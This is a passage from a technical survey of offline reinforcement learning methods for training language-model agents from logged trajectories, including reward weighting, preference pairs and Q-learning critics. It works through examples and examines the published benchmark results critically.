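A finer weight comes from asking for as much improvement as possible without moving far from the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$. In each state, the new policy should maximise

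$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A(s,a)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\beta(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving away. (Papers on preference training usually write $\beta$ for $\lambda$.) To find the maximum, define the policy

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\, e^{A(s,a)/\lambda}}{Z(s)}$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $A$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

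$$\lambda \log Z(s) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the penalty.

The developer then trains the model to match $\pi^*$. The log contains actions from $\pi_\beta$ rather than $\pi^*$, but a weight corrects for that:

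$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*}\left[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}\left[\frac{e^{A(s,a)/\lambda}}{Z(s)}\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

The right-hand side is SFT on the log with the weight $w = e^{A/\lambda}/Z(s)$.

In the earlier results-page example, the behaviour policy opens the first product 90% of the time and goes to the next page 10% of the time, with advantages of $+0.05$ and $-0.45$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the exponentials are 1.11 and 0.41, and $\pi^*$ opens the first product 96% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$, they are 1.65 and 0.01, and $\pi^*$ opens it 99.9% of the time. A very large $\lambda$ brings every weight close to 1, which is plain SFT. If the weights apply to whole attempts with rewards of 0 or 1, a very small $\lambda$ is equivalent to filtering, because it leaves only the successes on any task that has at least one.

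An exponential is always positive, so this loss never directly lowers the probability of a bad action. That probability falls only because better actions in the same state gain probability. An action that the behaviour policy never took has zero probability under $\pi^*$, however good it would have been. The method also needs advantages, which a developer can compute from a tree of attempts or estimate with a learned critic.

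*DRIFT* (2026) applies this equivalence to tasks with several turns. It samples trajectories from a fixed reference policy, computes a weight for each from its return, and runs SFT on the weighted trajectories. The method matched or exceeded multi-turn reinforcement learning baselines while using about the same training resources as SFT.

A failed trajectory counts against the actions in it only if its weight is negative. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) studies the weight $r - V$, where $r$ is the reward and $V$ is a tunable baseline. With $V = 0$ and rewards of 0 or 1, this is filtering. With $V$ at the average reward, it is the advantage from the policy gradient. Values in between give failures a smaller negative weight.

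### Weighting conversations by their reward

Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, weight every action in a conversation by that conversation's reward. Their method needs no advantage estimate and no $\lambda$, unlike the exponential form, which they credit to Peng and colleagues. The method is justified by the lower bound that Qin and Springenberg use for filtered SFT, which holds for any nonnegative reward.

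A developer can apply the method through a commercial fine-tuning service that accepts only ordinary SFT data. A conversation with a reward of 0.7 goes into the training set with probability 0.7, and one with a reward of 1.3 goes in once or twice, 1.3 times on average.

Raw rewards separate conversations poorly when the scores are close. If three attempts at a question score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the worst counts 78% as much as the best. A second version of the method standardises the scores for each question, as some versions of GRPO do, so the three weights become $+1$, $0$ and $-1$. With negative weights, the objective is no longer a lower bound on the expected reward, and its error can be large once the new policy has moved far from the old one.

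Mukherjee and colleagues tested both versions on six question-answering datasets. An 8-billion-parameter model answered a question, and a scripted teacher told it to think harder and then asked for a final answer. The model went through each task three times, GPT-4o scored the conversations, and every training method used the same log. The methods were compared on each dataset with and without written-out thinking. The standardised version had the highest accuracy in 7 of these 12 comparisons and tied for first in another.

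The standardised version of reward weighting beat filtering (SFT on only the highest-scoring conversations) by an average of 8.6 points when the model wrote out its thinking, but by only 2.1 points when it did not. On a maths-tutoring dataset without written thinking, DPO reached 21.0% and the standardised version 9.7%. Weighting by reward therefore looks like a sound default, but not clearly the best method.

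### AgentBrew: a log with no rewards

Spreading one reward over three turns does limited harm. Attempts at tasks in real applications are harder to score this way, because a single attempt can run past 100,000 tokens and the log may contain no reward. Lyu and colleagues designed AgentBrew for this situation and tested it on GitHub, the note-taking application Notion and PostgreSQL databases. The same model, Qwen3-32B, collected the log, labelled it and was then trained on the labelled log.

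To collect the log, the model looked up what existed in each application, such as repository names or database tables, then wrote tasks about those things and attempted them. Lyu and colleagues discarded attempts that hit the step limit and kept the rest, successful or not, which left about 8,500 trajectories.

Most of these attempts failed, so training on them directly would teach the agent the wrong response to a request. AgentBrew instead uses a model to change the request. The model reads the tool calls and the application's responses, but not the reasoning recorded at the time, which may describe progress that the responses contradict. It then removes from the request whatever the attempt did not complete. Suppose the shopping agent had to find a machine-washable pillow, 28 by 28 inches, for under 30 dollars, and bought one that met every condition except washability. The new request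 would leave out "machine-washable", and the failed attempt would become a correct demonstration of a slightly easier task.

The demonstration may still contain useless clicks. AgentBrew estimates each step's usefulness by how much it helps a reference model guess the rewritten instruction $\hat{x}$. Let $\mathcal{L}_t$ be the negative log-probability of $\hat{x}$ after the model has read the calls and responses up to step $t$, averaged over the tokens of the instruction. The credit for a step is the drop it causes:

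$$c_t = \mathcal{L}_{t-1} - \mathcal{L}_t$$

Apart from the averaging, this is the pointwise mutual information between the step and the instruction, given the earlier steps. It measures how much more probable the instruction becomes once the step is known. The credits add up exactly to the total drop over the attempt. AgentBrew then sets negative credits to zero and rescales the rest so that the largest weight in each attempt is 2:

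$$w_t = \frac{2\max(c_t, 0)}{\max_j \max(c_j, 0)}$$

With invented numbers, an attempt in the shop might work out as follows.

| Step | $\mathcal{L}_t$ | Credit | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any step | 3.0 | | |
| Search for 28-inch pillows | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Open a page for blankets | 2.3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Return to the results | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Open the page of the right pillow | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
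| Buy it | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The detour to the blankets drops out of training, as intended. But the purchase, without which the task fails, gets only a fifth of the weight of the click before it, because the product page had already revealed the instruction. The return to the results gets no weight, so the agent gets no practice in leaving a wrong page. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that information is a proxy for an action's contribution and may miss some causal effects.

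They also argue that the credits protect against badly rewritten instructions, because the steps of an attempt paired with such an instruction reveal little about it and so receive little credit. The measured credits show this pattern, but the rescaling undoes much of the protection. An attempt with credits of 0.01 and 0.02 gets the same weights as one with credits of 0.5 and 1.0, and an attempt drops out of training only if none of its credits is positive.

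Average accuracy rose from 9.5% for the original model to 18.2% with AgentBrew. Rejection sampling, here SFT on the attempts that a language-model judge approved, reached 12.3%. The paper gives percentages rather than counts, but they all fit a test of 28 GitHub, 28 Notion and 21 PostgreSQL tasks. The following counts of solved tasks assume those totals.

| Training | GitHub (28) | Notion (28) | PostgreSQL (21) | Total (77) |
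|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| SFT on the whole log | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Rejection sampling | 5 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| AgentBrew | 6 | 4 | 5 | 15 |

AgentBrew therefore solved six more tasks than rejection sampling. Four of them were on Notion, where the judge rejected nearly every attempt and left too little data to train on. The gap is 7.8 points, with a standard error of about 5.8 if the two results are independent, so chance could explain it. AgentBrew's reported average is also slightly off, at 18.2% when its three accuracies average 19.8%. The lower figure would fit if the agent had solved one fewer PostgreSQL task.

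The partial scores are better evidence because every task contributes to them, not only the few the agent completed. The average score rose from 49.0 to 58.7 with AgentBrew but fell slightly to 48.4 with rejection sampling. AgentBrew scored higher than rejection sampling in all three applications. On Notion, it scored 70.1 with both rewritten instructions and step weighting, 65.6 with the original instructions, and 61.6 with rewritten instructions but equal weights for all steps. Training on only the best 15% of the Notion attempts gave 61.7, so the low-quality attempts contained something useful.

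Training a second model, with 14 billion parameters, on the same labelled log raised the share of tasks it solved from 8.7% to 20.2%, with no new interaction. On the same assumption about the number of tasks, that is a rise from 6 solved tasks to 15.

Each rewritten instruction describes something the agent has already managed to do, so if no recorded attempt completes the hard part of a task, no training example will show how to do it.

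### Learning from pairs

AgentBrew uses only imitation learning. To make an action less likely, a developer can pair it with a better one and train on the pair with direct preference optimization (DPO).

The DPO loss comes from the same penalised optimum as the exponential weights, with a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in place of the behaviour policy. Applied to whole attempts at a task $x$, the formula for the optimum can be solved for the reward:

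$$R(\tau) = \lambda \log\frac{p^*(\tau\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid x)} + \lambda\log Z(x)$$

Suppose the probability that attempt $\tau^+$ beats attempt $\tau^-$ is $\sigma(R(\tau^+) - R(\tau^-))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both attempts are at the same task, so $\log Z(x)$ cancels. The environment's probabilities cancel too, because they are the same under both policies. Replacing the unknown optimum with the model in training gives the loss for a pair:

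$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\lambda\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)} - \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)}\right]\right)$$

If the two attempts have nothing in common, the loss pushes down every action in the failure, good or bad.

Now suppose the attempts come from one tree and share their first $k-1$ steps. For those steps, the states and actions are identical, so each sum contains the same terms:

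$$\sum_{t<k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} - \sum_{t<k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = 0$$

The shared steps drop out, whatever the model's probabilities are. If the pair contains only the two actions at the fork and nothing after them, the loss becomes

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right]\right)$$

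If the developer also includes the continuations, their terms stay in the loss, so training still makes a good click late in the losing branch less likely. With or without the continuations, the loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and losing sides, so it can decrease even while the preferred action becomes less likely.

Exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), from 2024, is an early method for training agents on pairs of whole trajectories. The agent first learns from expert demonstrations, then attempts the training tasks, and is then trained with DPO on pairs of better and worse attempts. *Agent Q*, a web-agent project from the same year, compares single steps instead. It searches over alternative actions in the environment and uses DPO to favour actions with higher estimated values over others at the same step. Whole-trajectory pairs are still used, for instance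 in the second training stage of the research agent by Zhou and colleagues.

### Pairs from a merged tree

Ye and colleagues merge a weak model's attempts into a tree and take their preference pairs from it. Wherever two continuations of a shared prefix have different average scores, the better and the worse one form a DPO pair for training the strong model. They also tried searching the tree for a path that takes the branch with the highest average score at each fork, then training the strong model to imitate that path with SFT.

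The main experiment used Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters as the weak model and Llama-2 with 13 billion as the strong one. The figures below are average rewards out of 100 on WebShop, ScienceWorld (a text simulation of school science experiments) and ALFWorld.

| Training of the strong model | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
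| The same, then ETO on its own attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 53.7 |
| DPO on pairs from the weak model's tree | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| SFT on the best path in that tree | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| DPO with expert attempts preferred to its own | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

The weak model scored between 41 and 47, so the strong model learned to do better than the attempts it trained on. A separate test on ALFWorld isolates the effect of the shared prefix. With Llama-3 as the strong model, SFT on expert demonstrations scored 59.7 and DPO on randomly paired attempts scored 60.4. DPO on tree pairs, which share a prefix, scored 61.9, so sharing a prefix added only 1.5 points.

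SFT on the best path scored higher still, at 65.7. This is surprising for a paper about learning from failures, because the SFT loss contains no failed action. Failures affect training only by lowering the averages that guide the search. Each leaf of the tree comes from one recorded attempt, so the chosen path has the same sequence of actions as some attempt in the log. In effect, the search filters attempts by how well their actions worked across all the attempts that included them. The comparisons don't include SFT on each task's highest-scoring attempt, so it is unclear how much the search adds to ordinary filtering.

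The gains depended on the strength of a penalty in the training loss and on the number of attempts per task. The DPO loss of Ye and colleagues includes a penalty for moving away from the weak model. On ScienceWorld, the strong model scored 54.9 with a penalty strength of 0.1 but 49.2 with 0.5, which is worse than SFT on expert demonstrations. The best-path method scored 58.2 on ScienceWorld with six attempts in each tree and 54.9 with seven.

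### The expert's action against the student's likeliest mistake

Tree pairs require several attempts at the same task, but many logs contain only one expert demonstration per task. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) builds preference pairs from these single demonstrations. At each recorded state, it treats the expert's action as preferred and an action from the model being trained as rejected.

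Training starts with SFT on the expert trajectories, and a frozen copy of the resulting model becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The algorithm then goes through recorded states and has the student propose four actions at each. It discards proposals that it cannot parse and those that match the expert's action (same tool, same arguments). From the rest, it selects the one with the highest probability under the student as the rejected action. If no proposals remain, it skips the state. The algorithm never executes the rejected action, so it doesn't need to run the environment. After a batch of updates, it collects new proposals from the updated student, for up to five rounds.

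Suppose the expert opens the second product on the results page because it is machine-washable, while the student would most likely open the first, which is not. SFT raises the probability of opening the second product, and the matching decrease is spread over all the alternatives. Training on the pair concentrates that decrease on opening the first product, the student's likely mistake.

The loss for these pairs is the sibling-action form of DPO, with a $\lambda$ that shrinks as the actions get longer:

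$$\lambda = \frac{0.008}{\sqrt{\max(|a^+|, |a^-|)}}$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the action. Without this adjustment, long actions would dominate short ones because they contain more tokens. Chen and Yuille add half of the ordinary SFT loss, which keeps the expert's action from losing probability along with the rejected one. For a 2-billion-parameter model on StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, removing that term from preference training lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 72.5%. Skipping the initial SFT lowered it to zero because the program could no longer parse the model's output.

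If the expert's tool calls all follow one format and the student's follow another, the model can reduce the loss by learning the format rather than which action is better. Chen and Yuille therefore write both actions in a pair in the same format and vary that format during training, for example by renaming the tools. They also insert a mistake and its correction into some histories, so that the student practises choosing the right action after an error.

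The most demanding test was the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent uses tools to help a simulated customer over a long conversation. The results below are for a 9-billion-parameter model, with three training runs per method.

| Training method | Tasks solved (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 1.8 |
| SFT | 21.7 | 2.2 |
| SFT with varied formats | 23.8 | 4.2 |
| DFT, a reweighted form of SFT | 33.0 | 3.0 |
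| ETO | 20.9 | 11.8 |
| GRPO, online | 40.0 | 2.5 |
| Agentic-DPO | 41.4 | 3.5 |

Agentic-DPO and GRPO performed about equally, with a difference well within the spread between runs. An Agentic-DPO step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, while a GRPO step took 13.6 times as long because GRPO makes fresh attempts for every update. Chen and Yuille attribute Agentic-DPO's extra time to processing the rejected action, so its figure may leave out the time for generating the proposals. None of these figures includes collecting the expert trajectories.

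SFT with varied formats lacks only the comparison with the student's own mistakes, so its row shows that most of Agentic-DPO's improvement came from the pairs. However, DFT uses no rejected actions and still achieved more than half of Agentic-DPO's improvement over SFT. ETO's large standard deviation suggests that whole-trajectory pairs gave a much less reliable signal.

The training data are released retail trajectories and the test uses the released retail tasks, but the paper does not state whether the two overlap. An overlap would inflate the scores of every trained method. It could also favour the offline methods over GRPO, because they learn directly from the expert's solutions.

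### When the rejected action is also right

Agentic-DPO treats any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake, without running it to check. But an agent can often complete a task in several ways. It might look up a customer's orders before or after the address, or open the product page for either of two pillows that meet the request. On τ-bench, a reply to the customer is also an action, so a polite paraphrase of the expert's reply may become the rejected action in a preference pair.

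The selection rule makes the problem worse for good students. Suppose the student gives the expert's action a probability of 0.5, an equally good alternative 0.4 and a real mistake 0.1. The rule rejects the alternative whenever it appears among the four proposals, which happens with probability

$$1 - 0.6^4 \approx 0.87$$

The real mistake becomes the rejected action only if it appears and the alternative doesn't, which happens with probability $0.6^4 - 0.5^4 \approx 0.07$. Most of the pairs from this state would teach the student to avoid something harmless. As training removes the obvious errors, more of the remaining differences will be harmless.

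Chen and Yuille prove that a small first update moves the student closer to the expert, even under this selection rule. They assume that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and note that the general case would need further conditions. When several actions work, moving closer to the expert doesn't necessarily increase the reward.

Losing an equally good alternative may do little damage as long as the expert's way works, because the agent can still finish the task. The damage becomes serious if the expert's choice is unavailable, for instance because the pillow is out of stock, and training has made the agent unlikely to choose the substitute.

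The τ-bench result is the best evidence that the benefits can outweigh this harm, because the benchmark scores whole tasks and training on the pairs raised success from 23.8% to 41.4%. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of recorded web tasks, Agentic-DPO scored 64.4% and SFT scored 45.6%. That improvement doesn't show whether the benefits outweigh the harm, because the score counts steps that match the recorded action, so an agent that had unlearned every valid alternative would not score any lower.

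A developer with access to the environment can check a doubtful pair by running both actions and comparing the outcomes. This requires some of the new runs that offline learning is meant to avoid, and a few lucky or unlucky continuations can still make the worse action look better. Asking a language model to judge the two actions avoids those runs but may not be reliable. When Lyu and colleagues had their model score its own actions on Notion, training with those scores gave an average of 54.7, compared with 61.6 when every action counted equally.

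## Can a value function learned from the log guide the agent?

If a developer cannot check an action by running it, they can train a model, called a critic, to predict the reward that would follow. The critic learns from the log and can score actions during training or while the agent is working. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that critics give feedback on single steps and can learn from another policy's data, but that the results depend heavily on the critic's accuracy.

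### Joining two attempts

Averaging over a tree estimates the value of a state, $V(s)$, by following attempts to their ends. The Bellman update instead works from one step at a time. It estimates the action value $Q(s,a)$, the expected future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a logged step with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, it moves $Q(s,a)$ toward the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

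The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually just below 1, so a reward counts for less the longer it takes to reach. At the last step the target is $r$. Repeating the update passes the final reward back to earlier steps in the attempt. Because the update takes the maximum over actions, each state gets the value of its best action rather than the policy's typical one.

Suppose the log holds two attempts at the pillow task. In attempt 1, the agent searches precisely, opens the wrong pillow from the results and buys it. In attempt 2, it searches vaguely and gets blankets, then searches precisely and reaches the same results page, opens the right pillow and buys it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the updates settle on these values:

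| Page | Action | Recorded in | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right pillow | Buy | Attempt 2 | 1 |
| Wrong pillow | Buy | Attempt 1 | 0 |
| Pillow results | Open the right pillow | Attempt 2 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 |
| Pillow results | Open the wrong pillow | Attempt 1 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| Blanket results | Search precisely | Attempt 2 | 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81 |
| Start | Search vaguely | Attempt 2 | 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73 |
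| Start | Search precisely | Attempt 1 | 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81 |

An agent that takes the best action on each page searches precisely, chooses the right pillow and buys it. Neither attempt follows this three-step route. Filtered SFT would have copied attempt 2, including its vague search.

The example works only because it treats the results page as one state. If the state is the agent's whole history, the two attempts are in different states when they reach that page, and the update never connects them. To connect attempts, a developer has to merge states, shorten the history, or rely on a neural network to give similar histories similar values.

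### Why the maximum selects errors

The update takes a maximum over every action the agent could take, which for a language model includes writing almost any text. The log contains only a few of these actions, so the critic's values for the rest are guesses.

Suppose the model could write 100 unlogged actions on the results page, each with a true value of 0.2. If the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest of the 100 estimates averages about 0.95, which is above the 0.90 value of opening the right pillow. The update then passes this inflated estimate back to the preceding search, and from there to earlier steps. An online agent would try the overrated action, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but offline training provides no such correction.

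Researchers developed two remedies on simulated control tasks before language agents became common. One changes the values assigned to unlogged actions, and the other avoids using those values.

### Conservative Q-learning

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a penalty to the critic's loss. In the form given by *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $y$ for the Bellman target under the new policy $\pi$, the loss is

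$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big]$$

The first term fits the critic to the log. The second lowers the values of actions that the new policy prefers and raises those of logged actions, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. If the critic were a table with a separate entry for each action, setting the derivative to zero with $y$ held fixed would give

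$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

On the earlier results page, the behaviour policy opens the first product 90% of the time and goes to the next page 10% of the time. If the new policy chooses each action half of the time and $\alpha = 0.1$, the value of going to the next page falls by 0.40 and the value of opening the product rises by 0.04. Averaged over the new policy's choices, the value falls by about 0.18. The average change is never positive, because it equals $-\alpha\sum_a (\pi-\pi_\beta)^2/\pi_\beta$. The method therefore gives a cautious estimate of the policy as a whole, but it can still overestimate the value of single actions that are common in the log.

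The log has no recorded result for an unlogged action, so no data directly counteracts the penalty on its value. The penalty would lower that value without limit in a table, but a network shares weights between logged and unlogged actions, which slows the decline. Levine and colleagues explain that the penalty therefore mainly affects unlogged actions with suspiciously high values, because the Bellman error counteracts it for logged actions.

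The penalty lowers the value of actions that are rare in the log, even good ones. If a good action makes up 10% of the log and the new policy wants to choose it 90% of the time, its value drops by $8\alpha$. This may explain why, in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), conservative Q-learning performed worse on two simulated robots as the share of random behaviour in the log rose.

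### Implicit Q-learning

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) avoids unlogged actions altogether. It first trains the state value on the logged actions with a lopsided squared error. Writing $u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, the loss is

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\big|\rho - \mathbf{1}[u<0]\big|\;u^2\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[u<0]$ is 1 when the action is worth less than $V(s)$ and 0 otherwise, so actions worth more than $V(s)$ have weight $\rho$ and those worth less have weight $1-\rho$. The result is an expectile, which equals the mean at $\rho = 0.5$ and approaches the best logged value as $\rho$ approaches 1.

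On the pillow results page, the two logged actions are worth 0.90 and 0. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\rho\,(0.9 - V) = (1-\rho)\,V \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = 0.9\rho$$

$V$ is 0.45 at $\rho = 0.5$, 0.63 at $\rho = 0.7$ and 0.81 at $\rho = 0.9$. The second step trains $Q$ toward $r + \gamma V(s')$, which doesn't require a maximum over actions. The third step trains the policy on logged actions, weighting each by $e^{A/\lambda}$, where $A = Q - V$.

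Setting $\rho$ very high is risky because the best logged value may just be the noisiest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as a compromise between using the best actions and guarding against noise. A high setting cut the total return by 16.2% in the tests of *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023).

A language agent's long histories rarely repeat exactly, so most logged states come with a single action, and a tabular value function would give the same $V$ for any $\rho$. The expectile therefore helps only if the network generalises between similar histories.

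### Choosing among proposals at inference

A critic can guide the agent without changing the agent's weights. The agent proposes several actions, the critic scores them, and the agent executes the one with the highest score. *Retrospex* (2024) trains the critic offline and scores each action by combining the critic's value with the agent's own probability for that action.

*QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic on rollout trees. A 7-billion-parameter model first learned from expert demonstrations through SFT, then explored the training tasks and recorded a tree for each one. It branched only in the early steps and stopped expanding branches that had zero reward. Each node's value is its reward plus 0.9 times the highest value among its recorded children, so the training target depends only on recorded actions. The critic is a second copy of the model with an added output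 layer, trained to predict these values.

Lin and colleagues rescale the values in each tree to run from 0 to 1. The highest value in a tree becomes 1 even if the best attempt earned a reward of only 0.3. The critic's scores therefore rank actions within a task better than they predict rewards.

During a task, the agent samples two actions at each step and executes the one the critic scores higher. The published procedure can also repeat the whole task and keep the attempt with the best actual reward. The fairest baseline is therefore "best of six", in which the SFT agent uses the same search budget to make six attempts without a critic and keeps the best. The scores are average rewards out of 100, and those for the last two benchmarks are measured on unseen task variations.

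| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |
| SFT, best of six | 67.9 | 57.6 | 69.4 |
| QLASS | 70.3 | 66.4 | 82.8 |

On WebShop, repeated attempts alone account for 4.8 of the 7.2 points that QLASS gains over SFT. On ALFWorld, they account for only 2.2 of 15.6, so the critic matters much more there. An agent making real purchases couldn't use repeated attempts, because it can't make six purchases and keep only the best one.

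Zhai, Yang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, need only one attempt per task. They collect data with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends a tree towards branches that have scored well or had few visits, and averages the outcomes at each node. From each finished tree they take the best attempt. At every step, its action becomes the preferred one and the lowest-valued sibling the rejected one. A separate model with 1.3 billion parameters learns from these pairs through DPO, and its score for an action is

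$$Q(s,a) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

With a 3.8-billion-parameter agent on WebShop, using the critic to choose among five proposals raised the average reward from 0.30 to 0.61, compared with 0.53 for ETO and 0.50 for keeping the best of five complete attempts. On HotPotQA, a benchmark of questions that need several searches, the critic raised the score from 0.20 to 0.35. Keeping the best of five attempts scored 0.34, a difference of one question, since the test had 100 questions with rewards of 0 or 1.

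All of this improvement comes from choosing among proposals at inference. The WebShop score stays at 0.30 with one proposal per step, but rises to 0.50 with three and 0.63 with seven. The extra proposals require more generated text but no more clicks in the shop. The critic also works with agents whose weights a developer can't change. Although it had learned only from the small agent's trees, the critic raised GPT-4-turbo's WebShop score from 0.58 to 0.64.

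### Separating planning from execution

A critic can also weight the training examples, so that the finished agent needs no search. *Divide and Conquer* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this in a system called GLIDER, where a planner chooses a subtask, such as going to the kitchen, and a controller carries it out over several steps. Both are the same language model with different prompts. The planner receives the reward the environment gives while the controller works, and the controller receives a reward of 1 for completing the subtask. This splits long tasks into shorter ones for the critic, with fewer steps between an action and its reward.

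GLIDER starts with SFT, then trains offline on a 1:2 mixture of expert and medium-quality trajectories. Its critic uses the expectile loss, and its policy uses exponential weights. However, the published loss for $V$ averages over actions sampled from the current policy instead of logged ones. As written, the critic therefore scores actions absent from the log, whereas implicit Q-learning avoids scoring them.

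With an 8-billion-parameter model, GLIDER scored 68.3 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks and 75.4 on unseen ALFWorld tasks. ETO, the best baseline, scored 52.3 and 64.2. Tests on ScienceWorld show how much each part contributed:

| Training | One level | Planner and controller |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 41.9 | 50.2 |
| Offline RL only | 50.2 | 57.1 |
| SFT, then offline RL | 53.9 | 68.3 |

Adding offline RL after SFT gains 12 points without the division and 18 with it. Some of this gain may come from the medium-quality trajectories rather than the critic. The data mixture matters, since using only expert data in the offline RL stage gave a score of 29.7, far below SFT alone. A critic has little basis for learning to tell good actions from bad ones when the log contains no failures.

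*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the planner and controller but drops the long history. The controller in its system, STEP-HRL, receives the current subtask, the latest observation and a short summary of progress that the model updates after every step. Different attempts can then arrive at nearly the same input, which may allow the Bellman update to join them. The summary may leave out a detail that matters, which is also the risk when merging nodes in a tree.

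The log combines expert trajectories with attempts by the SFT agent, again in a ratio of 1 to 2. The critic follows implicit Q-learning and trains only on logged actions. With the same 8-billion-parameter model, STEP-HRL scored 77.8 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks and 97.8 on unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with GLIDER's 68.3 and 75.4. The critic doesn't account for all of the improvement. Zhen and colleagues report that SFT with the new inputs already beat the earlier methods, and another language model, DeepSeek, had labelled the expert trajectories with subtasks and progress summaries. They also warn that the agent sometimes ends a subtask too early or too late, which biases the critic's values.

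### Keeping the critic near its data

*Self-evolving LLM Agents with In-distribution Optimization* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents Q-Evolve, which trains the critic and the policy on the same data. Each round combines expert demonstrations with the agent's recent attempts. Simple rules add small penalties for malformed actions, invalid actions and actions that change nothing. Q-Evolve trains the critic with implicit Q-learning, giving more weight to successful attempts and to later steps, which are closer to the outcome.

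The advantages come from the critic and the recorded rewards together:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\kappa A_{t+1}$$

With $\kappa = 0$, the advantage relies on the critic's estimate one step ahead. With $\kappa = 1$, the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving the recorded return minus $V(s_t)$. Settings of $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 balance the critic's bias against the randomness of a single attempt. The policy update then raises or lowers the probability of logged actions within limits that let bad actions lose more probability than good ones can gain, so the agent learns from failures without moving far toward actions it has seldom tried. After the update, the agent collects new attempts for the next round, so the full method is offline only within a round.

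With the same base model and benchmarks as QLASS, Q-Evolve scored 70.5 on WebShop, which is practically the same as QLASS's score. It scored 69.7 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks and 89.6 on unseen ALFWorld tasks. It completed nine more of the 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks than QLASS did, and its lead was larger on the 140 ALFWorld tasks of familiar types, where it scored 90.7 to QLASS's 77.9.

In this case, the gain comes from training. In Papernotes' summary of the same paper, which compares variants after one round of training on ALFWorld, the full method scored 86.6 on unseen tasks. A variant that used the critic only to choose among proposals scored 59.0, below the 67.2 of plain SFT. Replacing the limited update with exponential weights gave 67.9, hardly better than SFT, even though GLIDER and STEP-HRL use such weights successfully. Exponential weights can't directly lower the probability of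 a bad action, which may matter more when the log contains many failures.

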